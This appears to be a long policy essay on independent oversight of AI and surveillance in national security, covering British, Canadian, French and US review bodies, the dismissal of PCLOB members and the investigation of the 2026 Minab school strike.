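Britain calls its approval system the "double lock". A minister issues the warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect, except in urgent cases. The commissioner reviews whether the minister was entitled to find the surveillance necessary and proportionate. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the commissioners' office, to reconsider, but cannot go ahead without approval. Inspectors from the same office visit the agencies and examine their records.

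Judges rarely know much about machine learning, so the 2016 act also created a Technology Advisory Panel. Its scientists advise the Investigatory Powers Commissioner and ministers on how changing technology affects surveillance powers and how to reduce intrusion. The statistician Bernard Silverman was its first chair. The panel has no approval powers, but unlike the Ministry of Defence's ethics panel, it advises people who can refuse a warrant.

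One question for these advisers is how a judge should weigh an automated search. Muffy Calder, a computer scientist on the panel, studied this with Ardi Janjeva and Marion Oswald in a 2023 report for the Alan Turing Institute. People they consulted disagreed about whether automation makes surveillance more or less intrusive. Automation may mean fewer analysts read innocent people's messages, but it also lets an agency examine data that nobody would have had time to look at. The study proposed that agencies assess several factors together, including the data, the likely results, the design of the tool, and how much a person would inspect. It is much more useful to ask an agency about these factors than to ask whether it uses AI.

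In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights considered automated filtering under an older British law. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had used computers to search bulk traffic for selectors, such as email addresses. The court accepted that states may intercept in bulk but found that Britain had lacked adequate safeguards. No independent body had authorised the interception, and the warrants had not covered the categories of selector. The court called for independent approval at the start, supervision during the operation and review afterwards. It did not require a judge to approve each selector, because there were too many.

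The same reasoning would apply to an AI model. A judge cannot approve every retraining, but could approve the category of behaviour the model may be used to detect and leave inspectors to check the rest.

The double lock depends on what the agencies tell the judges. A case involving MI5, the domestic security service, showed this, though it concerned storage rather than algorithms. MI5 kept intercepted material on a computer system without proper controls on copying and deletion. People inside the service had known of serious risks for years before it told the Investigatory Powers Commissioner in early 2019. Meanwhile, judicial commissioners approved warrants believing that MI5 was following the required safeguards. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court for complaints about surveillance, found that MI5 had held material unlawfully between late 2014 and April 2019, but it did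 not quash the warrants.

The judges had read the applications correctly, but the applications wrongly described a faulty system. A model with an undisclosed error rate could mislead a commissioner in the same way, even if nobody lied.

Britain has since relaxed one control that affects AI. Agencies used to need a warrant for each bulk personal dataset, a collection of data about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the agency. They argued, fairly, that this made no sense for material any student could download to train a language model. A 2024 amending act created a lighter process for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. A judicial commissioner can approve a whole category for 12 months, and the agency can then add datasets that fit it. However, a dataset that seems harmless alone can reveal a good deal when a model combines it with others, and the commissioner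 approves the category without seeing the combination. The act has no separate warrant for training a model or for using it on something new.

### Canada's reviewers

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) has a broader mandate than the other bodies. It can review national security and intelligence work in any federal department, so it can still review an AI model that moves from the spy agency to the border agency or the armed forces. By law it can see any document it needs except cabinet confidences, but it can only make findings and recommendations. A separate official, the Intelligence Commissioner, who must be a retired judge, makes a binding decision on whether to approve certain ministerial authorisations before they take effect.

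In 2022, NSIRA published a review of how the border agency selects air passengers for closer checks. Computers compared passengers' data with "scenarios", which are combinations of traits that officials associated with risks such as terrorism or smuggling. An officer then looked at the matches. NSIRA found that the agency did not always have good evidence for the traits it chose, which created a risk of discrimination. The agency also did not document its decisions well enough for anyone to verify that they all followed the rules.

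Anyone who has audited a machine-learning system would recognise those problems, although people had written these scenarios by hand. A judge approving the programme in advance would probably have seen a lawful purpose and a lawful source of data. The weakness appeared only when reviewers asked why a particular trait was on the list, and the agency did not have to remove that trait.

NSIRA has also begun a review of how Canadian security agencies define, use and oversee AI. Asking for definitions first is useful because an agency that defines AI more narrowly than others may leave out much of its relevant software. A review across departments could also show whether one agency has reused another's model, which reviewers could not learn from any single warrant.

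The best Canadian example of a mismatch between warrants and analysis predates NSIRA. Federal Court judges had given the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) warrants to intercept communications. From 2006 the service kept metadata from these intercepts, including data about people who posed no threat, and searched it for patterns at a data analysis centre. The judges learned of this almost ten years later from a report by NSIRA's predecessor, which reviewed the service but had no power to stop it. In 2016 the court ruled that keeping the data was illegal and that the service had breached its duty to be candid.

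Neither body could have done this alone, because the judges had the power to forbid the analysis centre but only the reviewers could see it. The reviewers also helped by publishing what they found.

### Logs, direct access and engineers

Overseers have tried several ways of monitoring a system after it is approved. The easiest is to make the agency keep logs. Before examining material from bulk interception, a British analyst must record why doing so is necessary and proportionate, and inspectors read a sample of these explanations. This works when a person chooses each search. But if a model ranks a million accounts overnight, there may be no analyst to write an explanation, and a log of who opened the results would not show which accounts the model had ranked too high or too low.

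A useful log for a model would need to record the version, the training data, the alert threshold, the purpose of each run and the number of people it flagged. France's renewal requests already include the number of people flagged and an analysis of relevance. Keeping these records would not be burdensome, because competent engineers keep them to find their own mistakes. The Canadian border agency's poor documentation suggests that agencies don't always keep them unless required to.

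Logs are of little use to an overseer who has to ask the agency for them, so several bodies have pressed for direct access, with varying results. The 2026 law gave the CNCTR permanent, complete and direct access to the data that algorithms use. Previously, the law gave it such access only to the algorithms and to data collected after an alert. The CNCTR can now study what an algorithm ignored, which it would need to do to estimate how many threats the algorithm misses, but only until the GIC destroys the data. Members can also view data collected after an alert without leaving their own offices.

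In its early annual reports, NSIRA complained that staff at the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, searched for records on its reviewers' behalf instead of letting them search for themselves. An honest employee can overlook a file that a reviewer would have recognised as important, and a reviewer who sees only what someone else has selected can't be confident that nothing was left out.

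Direct access requires staff who can make sense of what they find. The CNCTR had 22 staff in 2025. Over its first ten years it received an average of nearly 84,000 requests a year, or about 3,800 per member of its 2025 staff. Its president told Jourda that it was at the limit of its capacity and that more algorithms would make this worse. The agencies expected to launch more algorithms in 2026. CNCTR's *Annual Report* (2025) also notes that the use of computer data collection, which produces far more material to inspect than a phone tap, had more than doubled in five years.

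Oversight bodies get technical expertise in different ways. NSIRA hired technologists to work alongside its lawyers, while Britain's commissioners draw on part-time scientists who also hold university posts. Outside scientists are more likely than staff to know the latest research, but less likely to be available when an inspector finds a strange file. To test a model itself rather than read the agency's test results, an oversight body would need staff and a secure computer on which to run the model. The public reports contain much more about access to files than about overseers running their own tests.

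### Approval or inspection?

Prior approval matters especially in secret surveillance because innocent people almost never discover that a model has flagged them, and so cannot complain. It can also improve a design early, as the French commission's long discussions about parameters show. The TIB can end an authorisation, and the agency must then seek a better one or give up.

The weakness of prior approval is that approvers see only an application. The judges in the MI5 and CSIS cases had real power but used it with incomplete information, for about two years in the MI5 case and about ten in the CSIS case. More frequent approval would not solve this, and for software it quickly becomes impractical. If engineers retrain a model every week and each review takes 30 days, four newer versions will exist by the time the reviewers approve the first.

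Inspectors can see those newer versions and any shortcuts left off the form, but usually late. The Dutch services had held the five datasets for years before CTIVD ordered their destruction, and NSIRA examined the border agency's scenarios after officers had been using them on travellers. Where the inspector can only recommend changes, the agency can also delay its response or reject the recommendations.

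In *La Quadrature du Net*, the 2020 case on phone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice allowed automated analysis of everyone's traffic data only during a serious threat to national security, and only if a court or independent body could review the measure and issue a binding decision. It also required states to re-examine the models and criteria regularly for reliability, and to have a person check each match before acting on it. France's current procedure draws heavily on that judgment. In 2021, after the Conseil d'État held that an advisory opinion from the CNCTR was not enough, French legislators required the government to wait for a Conseil d'État ruling before overriding the CNCTR.

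Lawyers could set measurable limits for autonomous weapons, and the same approach would work for surveillance models. A judge could approve a model's purpose, its data and a limit on errors, and an inspector could switch the system off if it exceeded that limit. The Dutch temporary act provides the power to halt an operation but doesn't set a limit on errors. France has regular counts of alerts, but its law sets no maximum.

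If the judge had set a ceiling of 15,000 false alarms a month for the recruiter model, the first version would have passed and the second would have failed, regardless of how the engineers described the update. Somebody would have to count the false alarms by following up a sample of the people flagged, which is slow work for an office as stretched as the CNCTR. Counting the recruiters the model missed would be harder still, because the agency may never learn who they were.

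## Independence: who can appoint, fund and dismiss the overseers

An inspector who can switch off a surveillance model may hesitate to do so if the minister in charge can dismiss the inspector. Overseers' independence from this pressure depends on who appoints them, how long they serve, who can remove them, who sets their budget, who hires their staff, and whether they can publish without permission. A strong rule on one of these points can't make up for a missing rule on another. For example, a six-year term gives little protection to a member whom the president can dismiss in the first year.

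PCLOB, the American board that reviews counterterrorism programmes, is a good test case because Congress has already restructured it once to make it more independent.

### How Congress designed PCLOB

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2004, on the advice of the 9/11 Commission. It placed the board inside the White House, where members served "at the pleasure of the President". According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), White House staff made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report, and one member, Lanny Davis, resigned over the edits. In August 2007 Congress moved the board out of the White House and deleted the "pleasure of the President" clause, but did not replace it with another rule on dismissal.

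| Part of independence | PCLOB's rule since 2007 | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The president nominates five members and the Senate confirms them; no more than three may belong to one party | The president can leave seats empty |
| Term | Six years, plus up to a year while waiting for a successor | Most members have left early |
| Removal | None | Judges disagree about what the silence means |
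| Budget | Congress sets it: $13.7 million for 2026 | Small for the number of programmes |
| Staff | The board hires its own | One identified technologist among 25 people in 2023 |
| Publication | The board must publish as much as secrecy rules allow, and its regular reports must include minority views | Drafts go through a classification review |

The board needs three members for a quorum. It can read classified files and question officials, but it can only advise. It cannot issue a subpoena (a legal order to hand over evidence). To get documents from someone outside the executive branch, it must ask the attorney general, who can refuse but must explain why and tell Congress. This seriously limits its oversight of AI, because the contractor that trained a model often holds the records an inspector would need, and the attorney general works for the president whose programme the board is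 reviewing.

PCLOB's mandate is also narrow. It could probably examine the hypothetical targeting tool if the army used it against a terrorist group, but not if the army used it in a war with another state.

Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, a 2024 article by Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union, reports that the chair is the only full-time member of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB). The board had a budget of $12.3 million in 2023, while the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general alone had $214.9 million. By the time the article was published, PCLOB had issued eight public reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-up assessments.

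### What the 2014 reports changed

The board's best work came soon after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked details of American surveillance in 2013. In January 2014 it concluded, by three votes to two, that the law did not authorise the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records and that the government should end the programme. In July it found that the core of the surveillance under Section 702, which lets agencies collect foreigners' messages without a warrant, was lawful.

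The two reports made 22 recommendations, 12 in the first and 10 in the second. In February 2016 the board judged that agencies had carried out every one at least in part, or had taken significant steps to do so. This count is generous, because a recommendation can stay in the "significant steps" group for years and the board was assessing the success of its own advice.

The change to the telephone programme is better evidence because anyone can check it. President Obama did not end bulk collection when the board recommended it. In May 2015 a federal appeals court agreed with the board's reading of the law, and in June Congress banned the practice. It is hard to tell how much of this was the board's doing. Snowden's leak had already made the programme notorious, and a separate group of presidential advisers had recommended major changes a month before the board published. But the board had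 access to the secret files and published a detailed legal argument that the judges could use. Courts have also relied on its reports to describe how Section 702 works, because much else about that programme is classified.

Another of the board's recommendations, that outside lawyers should argue against the government in the secret surveillance court, had a longer effect. Congress provided for this in the 2015 law. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), one such lawyer later warned the court that checks on foreign travellers could expose Americans' identities. Limits on those checks followed. The blog post is critical of the limits, so its account is fairly reliable evidence that the lawyer had some influence.

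### Three dismissals and a lost quorum

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed the board's three Democrats asking them to resign within two days, without giving a reason. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, refused and kept working until 27 January, when they lost access to their email accounts. The official then wrote to their private addresses to confirm that their posts had ended four days earlier. When LeBlanc asked for a copy of the president's order, the official replied that the email was the order.

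The chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, lost her post too. That left one member, the Republican Beth Williams, because the fifth seat was already empty.

Without a quorum, the board cannot open or close projects, according to The Record, though its staff can continue projects that members approved earlier. Williams said in a speech that she could still issue reports in her own name, advise the executive and brief Congress.

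The president could have reached nearly the same result without dismissing anyone. Franklin had only six days left to serve, and Felten could stay no later than January 2026. If the White House had nominated nobody, the board would have lost its quorum by then, and courts would have had no dismissal to review. According to PCLOB's *Semi-Annual Reports* page, the board had previously lacked a quorum from January 2017 until October 2018 and could not issue its regular reports.

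### Where the law stands

LeBlanc and Felten sued. To win, they had to show both that Congress meant to stop presidents from dismissing board members without cause and that the Constitution lets Congress do so.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them on both. The statute does not explicitly limit the president's power to remove members, but Walton inferred a limit from the board's structure and function. Congress had moved the board out of the White House, deleted the clause saying that members served at the president's pleasure, and added fixed terms. Walton ordered the government to reinstate both members.

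The order lasted less than six weeks. On 1 July three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended it in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) while they considered the government's appeal. They reasoned that Congress must use very clear language to limit the president's power to remove officials. Courts have occasionally inferred a limit, but only for bodies that decide cases as a court does, and PCLOB merely analyses and advises. Later that month, the full D.C. Circuit declined to reconsider the suspension.

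On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business, from being dismissed at will by the president. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent on which independent agencies had relied for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of commissions at will. The court did not fully define executive power, but said that an agency exercises it when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, for example by issuing rules or bringing lawsuits.

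PCLOB does none of that, so *Slaughter* does not settle its case. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Roberts accepted that some offices carry no executive power. But his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, neither of which resembles a surveillance watchdog.

The appeals court heard argument in November 2026. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the dismissed members' lawyer again relied on the changes Congress made to the statute in 2007. The Justice Department had drawn the opposite conclusion from those changes. According to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal protections* (2025), its lawyers called it implausible that Congress would have created removal protection while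 rewriting so much of the statute. The department's argument is simpler, since Congress could have added the protection in one sentence. But Walton's reading better explains why Congress deleted the old clause.

The court does not appear to have ruled by early December, so for now the president can dismiss PCLOB's members at will. Even if Felten and LeBlanc won, the board would still lack a quorum, because Felten's time on the board has run out and LeBlanc, whose term lasts until 2028, would be only the second member.

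### A surveillance report with one member in office

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026 unless Congress renewed it. LeBlanc and Felten had predicted that the board was highly unlikely to finish a report in time without them, but its staff published one on 2 April. According to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, the staff concluded that the programme remained very valuable and that recent reforms had improved compliance. They also warned that FBI agents might now be too reluctant to search the collected messages for information about Americans.

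Critics attacked the report mainly because of who was left to oversee it. Kia Hamadanchy of the ACLU called it the product of one member hostile to civil liberties and said nobody should take it seriously. A spokesperson for the board replied that staff had followed rules for working without a quorum, which the full board adopted in October 2024. That answers the charge of impropriety but leaves open whether the report was one-sided.

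FBI searches for Americans fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose by about a third to 7,413 in 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's post describes this as a continuing dramatic drop, which is true of the two years together but not of the second. Agents complied with the search rules 98.5 per cent of the time.

In *Wyden: Reforms to stop spying on Americans* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, was more worried about "sensitive" searches, which look for the communications of journalists and of political and religious organisations. He said these had more than tripled in a year and that the FBI would not explain why. The figure came from the staff's own report, so they had not hidden the increase. Wyden also complained that the staff had left out a secret interpretation of the law affecting Americans' privacy, which the board had covered in a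 classified annex in 2023. Because the interpretation is secret, outsiders can't judge how serious the omission is.

The bigger loss is probably disagreement among members. In 2023 a majority of the board wanted the surveillance court to approve searches for Americans' communications, and Williams dissented, so readers in Congress could compare the two arguments. By 2026 Williams was the only member left, and she had published an article urging Congress to renew the law. She may have been right, but nobody on the board could write the opposing argument.

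Her closeness to the administration makes this harder to overlook. In March 2026, in Fox News' *After Epic Fury*, she praised the president, who could dismiss her at will, for his "decisive steps" against Iran.

The staff can still criticise an agency. Later in 2026 they published a study of how the FBI ranks domestic terrorism threats. They credited the bureau's effort but found that the process lacked rigour and that its results did not meaningfully affect where resources went, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press* page. This is real oversight, though finding that the FBI is inefficient is less awkward for a president than finding that it is breaking the law.

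### What became of the AI inquiry

In July 2024 the board began looking into AI in counterterrorism and held a public forum on it. More than two years later it has published no general report on the subject. In November 2026, the projects on PCLOB's *Current Oversight Projects* page included facial recognition at airports and the FBI's use of commercial data, but not AI.

The missing entry is odd because a board without a quorum can't close a project. Most likely, members lost their posts before voting to make the inquiry a formal project, in which case the staff could not take it much further. Alternatively, the web page may be incomplete.

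The staff covered part of the subject in a November 2025 report on the FBI's use of open and commercial data. *AI tools central to FBI counterterrorism efforts, US privacy board says* (Swift and Dinzeo, 2025) describes the report's finding that tools such as Clearview AI, which matches faces against photographs from the internet, had become important to FBI counterterrorism. This is useful, but it covers only one agency. A full inquiry could also have examined how often such tools pick out the wrong person when the NSA or the CIA uses them.

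Congress gave PCLOB $13.7 million for 2026, more than it had in 2023, so a lack of money does not explain the gap. The board's *Congressional Budget Justifications* page shows a request for another 5 per cent in 2027. An oversight body can evidently lose the power to choose what it investigates while keeping its offices, staff and budget.

### Inspectors general, and offices that lost their staff

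Inspectors general had the explicit legal protection that PCLOB lacked. A president may remove one, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice with detailed, case-specific reasons. On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without doing either. (The inspectors general for the Justice Department and Homeland Security, whose offices had just audited AI, kept their jobs.)

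Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the president had obviously broken the law, but declined to reinstate them. She reasoned that if they returned, the president could send Congress the notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

A notice rule is useful when a president follows it, because it gives legislators the reasons for a dismissal and 30 days to question them. But the case shows that the rule cannot keep an inspector in office. The inspectors general had clear statutory text on removal and won, yet they are still out of office. PCLOB's members lost on appeal, at least for now, because their statute had no such text.

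Officials can also weaken an oversight office while leaving its head and its legal duties in place. Homeland Security's civil rights office had roughly 150 staff in March 2025, when the department moved to dismiss nearly all of them. A spokeswoman described the office and two others as "internal adversaries" that slowed operations. After advocacy groups sued, the department said it would still carry out its legally required duties. A much smaller office may satisfy the statute, which creates the office without setting a minimum number of staff, but a handful of people can't investigate complaints across a department of about 260,000, let alone finish the office's draft framework for AI risks.

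In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and stop using contractors, which he said would save more than $300 million a year. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. The armed services do run their own tests, but they also want the weapons they test, and Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust them to report bad results.

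A president who removes the testing office's director must tell Congress why, which gives the director some protection. No such duty applied to the cuts that removed half of the office's staff. Congress had also written the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center into law, but it faced cuts too.

In AI oversight, losing testers may do more damage than losing a board member. A president can fill an empty seat within months if the Senate cooperates, but few people know how to test a target-recognition model in snow, and a technology company will pay them more.

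### Must a president be able to dismiss a watchdog?

The constitutional case for dismissal at will starts from Article II, which gives "the executive power" to one president. The *Slaughter* majority infers that anyone who uses that power does so on the president's behalf. Hardly anyone disputes the text itself, but there is disagreement about what follows from it.

The majority next argues that executive power includes the power to remove subordinates, relying on debates in the First Congress in 1789 and on later practice. Justice Sotomayor points out in her dissent that the Constitution has no clause on dismissing officials and that the convention that drafted it did not debate the subject. The dissenters also found a much wider range of opinion among the founders and early commentators than the majority admits, and noted that Congress has been creating independent commissions since 1887.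 The historical evidence looks too mixed to support a rule as firm as the majority's, though the majority's reading is now the law.

The argument from democracy is that voters can hold a president responsible for what officials do only if the president can control those officials. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* reports Roberts's version of it, in which officials answer to the president and the president answers to the people. The argument is strong for an agency that fines companies, because someone the agency has treated badly should be able to vote against whoever runs it.

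Roberts's argument works much less well for a watchdog. Voters and legislators can judge a president's secret programmes only if someone reports on them honestly, and a president who can dismiss that person has some control over the evidence. LeBlanc and Felten's *Complaint* (2025) argues that board members could not give Congress candid advice if criticising the executive might cost them their posts. In Bovens's terms, Congress is the forum and the president is the actor who must explain. Letting the president choose Congress's sources of information weakens the accountability that Roberts wants to protect.

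The argument also depends on PCLOB exercising executive power, which is awkward for the government. The appeals judges denied the members implied protection because the board only analyses and advises. But there is a good case that such a body exercises no executive power in *Slaughter*'s sense, since it does nothing to private parties.

The government can fairly argue that PCLOB sits in the executive branch, has access to its classified information and advises the president, who may reasonably want to choose advisers. This argument applies to the board's advisory role, but not to its reports to Congress.

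Congress could set up a separate surveillance board to help with its own functions. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies for that purpose, so long as it does not impose them on the president. GAO already works this way. It belongs to the legislative branch, and its head serves a 15-year term and can be removed only through Congress. The president could not dismiss the members of a board built on that model, but the board might get access to fewer files. Intelligence agencies have long resisted GAO's audits, and they would have more grounds to refuse files to a congressional body than to one in their own branch.

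### Patel and Toomey's board for AI

Patel and Toomey proposed in 2024 that Congress either enlarge PCLOB or create a similar body to oversee all AI in national security systems. The body would have covered the systems that OMB's rules leave out, including intelligence tools and autonomous weapons, and could have reviewed them from planning through later updates. If a system's risks to people's rights outweighed its benefits, the body could have recommended that the agency stop using it.

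The proposal would fix several of PCLOB's known faults. All members would work full time, some would know machine learning, and they could consult a committee of outside technical experts. The law would specify their access to models, training data and test results. A 2021 bill, described in LegiList's *AI in Counterterrorism Oversight Enhancement Act*, would have done the same for PCLOB. Each agency would also have to name a senior official to notify the body of every AI system the agency used or planned to use, which would partly address the problem of unlisted systems.

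The body could not have ordered anyone to stop, so it would have been weaker than the Dutch or British commissioners. Patel and Toomey also acknowledged that it would not replace the need to tell people when an AI system had affected them and give them a remedy.

Members of the proposed board probably would not have kept their seats through 2025. The article stresses independence from the agencies and keeps PCLOB's six-year terms, but contains no rule on removal. A clear rule might not have helped much. Trump dismissed members of the FTC and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) even though their statutes limited removal. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025) reports that the appeals court upheld the NLRB dismissal, even before *Slaughter*.

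Some of its work might have outlasted its members. NSPM-11 could cancel the inventories of the 2024 framework because a president had ordered them and a later president could withdraw the order. But a president can't repeal a statutory duty to notify an oversight body of each AI system. Agencies might have ignored such a duty, as the White House ignored the notice rule for inspectors general, but staff could at least have told Congress that the notices had stopped.

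The quorum rule would also need to change. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum requirements as a way for Congress to limit presidents' control of commissions after *Slaughter*, since the Senate can refuse to confirm nominees and leave an agency unable to act. That might restrain a president's use of a regulator, but it frees the president from a watchdog's scrutiny, because an empty board cannot open an inquiry. Congress could instead let any sitting member open one, or let senior staff do so when no members are left.

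Requiring prior approval avoids this problem, because if the Dutch review board had no members, the hacking that needs its approval would have to stop. Congress could require prior approval for the riskiest AI. But a board that can block a military system plainly exercises executive power, so after *Slaughter* the president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will, including for blocking a system the president wants to use.

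## Investigations and legislatures after military AI is used

On 28 February 2026, a school day and the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, according to Outlook India's *US Strike On Iran School In Minab*. Iranian officials have given higher figures.

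US forces were using AI to help choose targets in that campaign, so the strike is a test of whether anyone can find out what AI contributed to a mistake and then impose consequences. More than nine months later, the Pentagon does not appear to have published its findings.

### What an investigator needs to see

AI can contribute to a bad strike in several ways, and each needs a different fix. If a model flags a school as a target because it misclassified an image, engineers need to retrain it. If officers take the building from an old list and use software only to rank it or match it with a missile, somebody needs to correct the list. If software produces targets so fast that nobody has time to recheck the old entries, commanders need to change how they use it.

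| Evidence | What it could reveal | What is public about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation as officers saw it | Whether software proposed the building, ranked it or played no part | Nothing official |
| The data behind it, with dates | Whether the error began in an old record | Press accounts of outdated intelligence |
| The time allowed | Whether anyone could have checked | Nothing about this target |
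| The officers' reasons | Whether they checked the target or trusted the software | Investigators held interviews, but the Pentagon has not released them |
| Preserved logs and the exact model version | Whether engineers can reproduce the result | Nothing official |

If the military saved the model and its data from that morning, engineers could rerun the software and see whether it listed the building. They could then correct the old record and run it again. If the building was no longer on the list, the error was probably in the data. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so they would have to repeat the test many times. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that this kind of reconstruction is difficult for some complex systems, according to Military Times.

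Timing matters because a person can approve a target without examining it. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told the same hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's model Claude, working inside the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare each one with fresh satellite images, the checks would take 500 hours, which would occupy about 63 analysts for an eight-hour shift. The military may have had that many analysts, or may have done the checks weeks earlier. A log of when each officer opened and approved a target would show when the reviews happened and how long they took.

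Officers should write down their reasons at the time, because memories change once people learn that children have died. The records also have to be kept. In 2015 a Dutch air strike on a bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, killed at least 70 civilians. An independent commission reported on the strike in January 2025 without having seen the video of it, which the defence ministry had believed lost. The ministry found the footage at an air base two months later.

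### AI's part in the Minab strike

US officials have confirmed only the general use of AI. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that they said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons. This does not show that Maven had anything to do with the school.

The school building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating it from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website. A preliminary US inquiry found that officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a reprint from the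 New York Times.

Someone in the US government seems to have known that the building was a school. An official told the Associated Press that military records had identified it as one years earlier, but that this information had not been properly integrated into the targeting systems. The Decoder summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site, and that investigators blamed a missed note and systems that did not share information. These accounts rely on unnamed officials, who may be the same people, but the accounts are consistent, and nobody in the government has offered a detailed alternative explanation.

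Accounts of AI's role are less consistent. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people and stale data. Futurism quotes the New York Times as reporting that investigators were also examining whether AI models or "data crunching programs" were to blame. In October, a Bloomberg article reprinted by The Straits Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported investigators' findings that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike.

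The October account deserves more weight because it describes what investigators found after months of work, while the Semafor article appeared within weeks of the strike. But the October account doesn't identify the software or explain what officers relied on it to do. Both accounts could be right, since trusting software too much is a human mistake. So far, no public evidence shows that a model picked out the school.

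An AI supplier may be unable to tell investigators how the military used its software. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive admitted in an interview that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran. Unless the company has logs that he did not know about, investigators will have to depend on the Pentagon's logs.

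AI might also have prevented the strike. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the September hearing that AI can detect changes in imagery, such as a new wall. An article in Lawfare argues that the problem is the Pentagon's practice rather than the use of AI in targeting. That is plausible here, because a person or a machine relying on a ten-year-old label could have chosen the same target.

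### Who has investigated

In March, Hegseth announced that Central Command had appointed a general from outside the command to investigate the strike, according to WFMD. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the inquiry would include interviews with everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike. An outsider is a better choice than an officer whose colleagues planned the attack. But the general reports to Central Command, so the organisation that conducted the strike received the findings first, and the public has still not seen them.

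The findings reached Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. An official told CNN that the later delay came from a need to look further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers. That explanation is less convincing because the Pentagon had put off the intelligence review and still not requested it by early July, according to CNN reporting summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

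In October, sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, although officials had described it as nearly complete for months. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was continuing. President Trump had said in the summer that he had not read the report and "I don't think it was us", according to The New Indian Express' *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*.

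In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that US forces hit the school, that they had acted recklessly and that the attack was a war crime, according to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*. The mission said the United States had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it sufficiently. This differs somewhat from the explanation based on an old database entry, though both could be true if officers trusted a fresh tip because the database still labelled the building as military.

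The mission could not make the Pentagon hand over Maven's logs, so its findings are much better evidence about the missing checks than about the software. The legal question also depends on those logs. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* goes further and argues that a gross failure to verify a target can serve as evidence of recklessness or intent. An officer would argue in defence that the screen showed a confirmed naval building with no sign of doubt, which only a record of the screen could confirm or refute.

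Few bodies could then punish anyone. The US military can discipline or try its own members, but does not appear to have announced doing either. The UN mission can preserve evidence for others to use in prosecutions. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, and American courts rarely hear claims about strikes abroad.

### The civilian-harm programme before the war

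The Pentagon had a programme to prevent and investigate mistakes like this one. Its August 2022 action plan listed 133 actions under 11 objectives, all due by the end of September 2025. The objective on mistaken targets included training "red teams" to challenge the identification of a target before a strike. Congress had also required the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons and help commands apply them.

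The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) reviewed the plan in a report dated 13 May. It found that the Pentagon had made real progress by February 2025, with seven objectives mostly complete and four partly complete (an appendix counts six and five). The Pentagon had issued a department-wide policy, updated its targeting manual and hired specialists, but it had not finished any of the objectives by the deadline.

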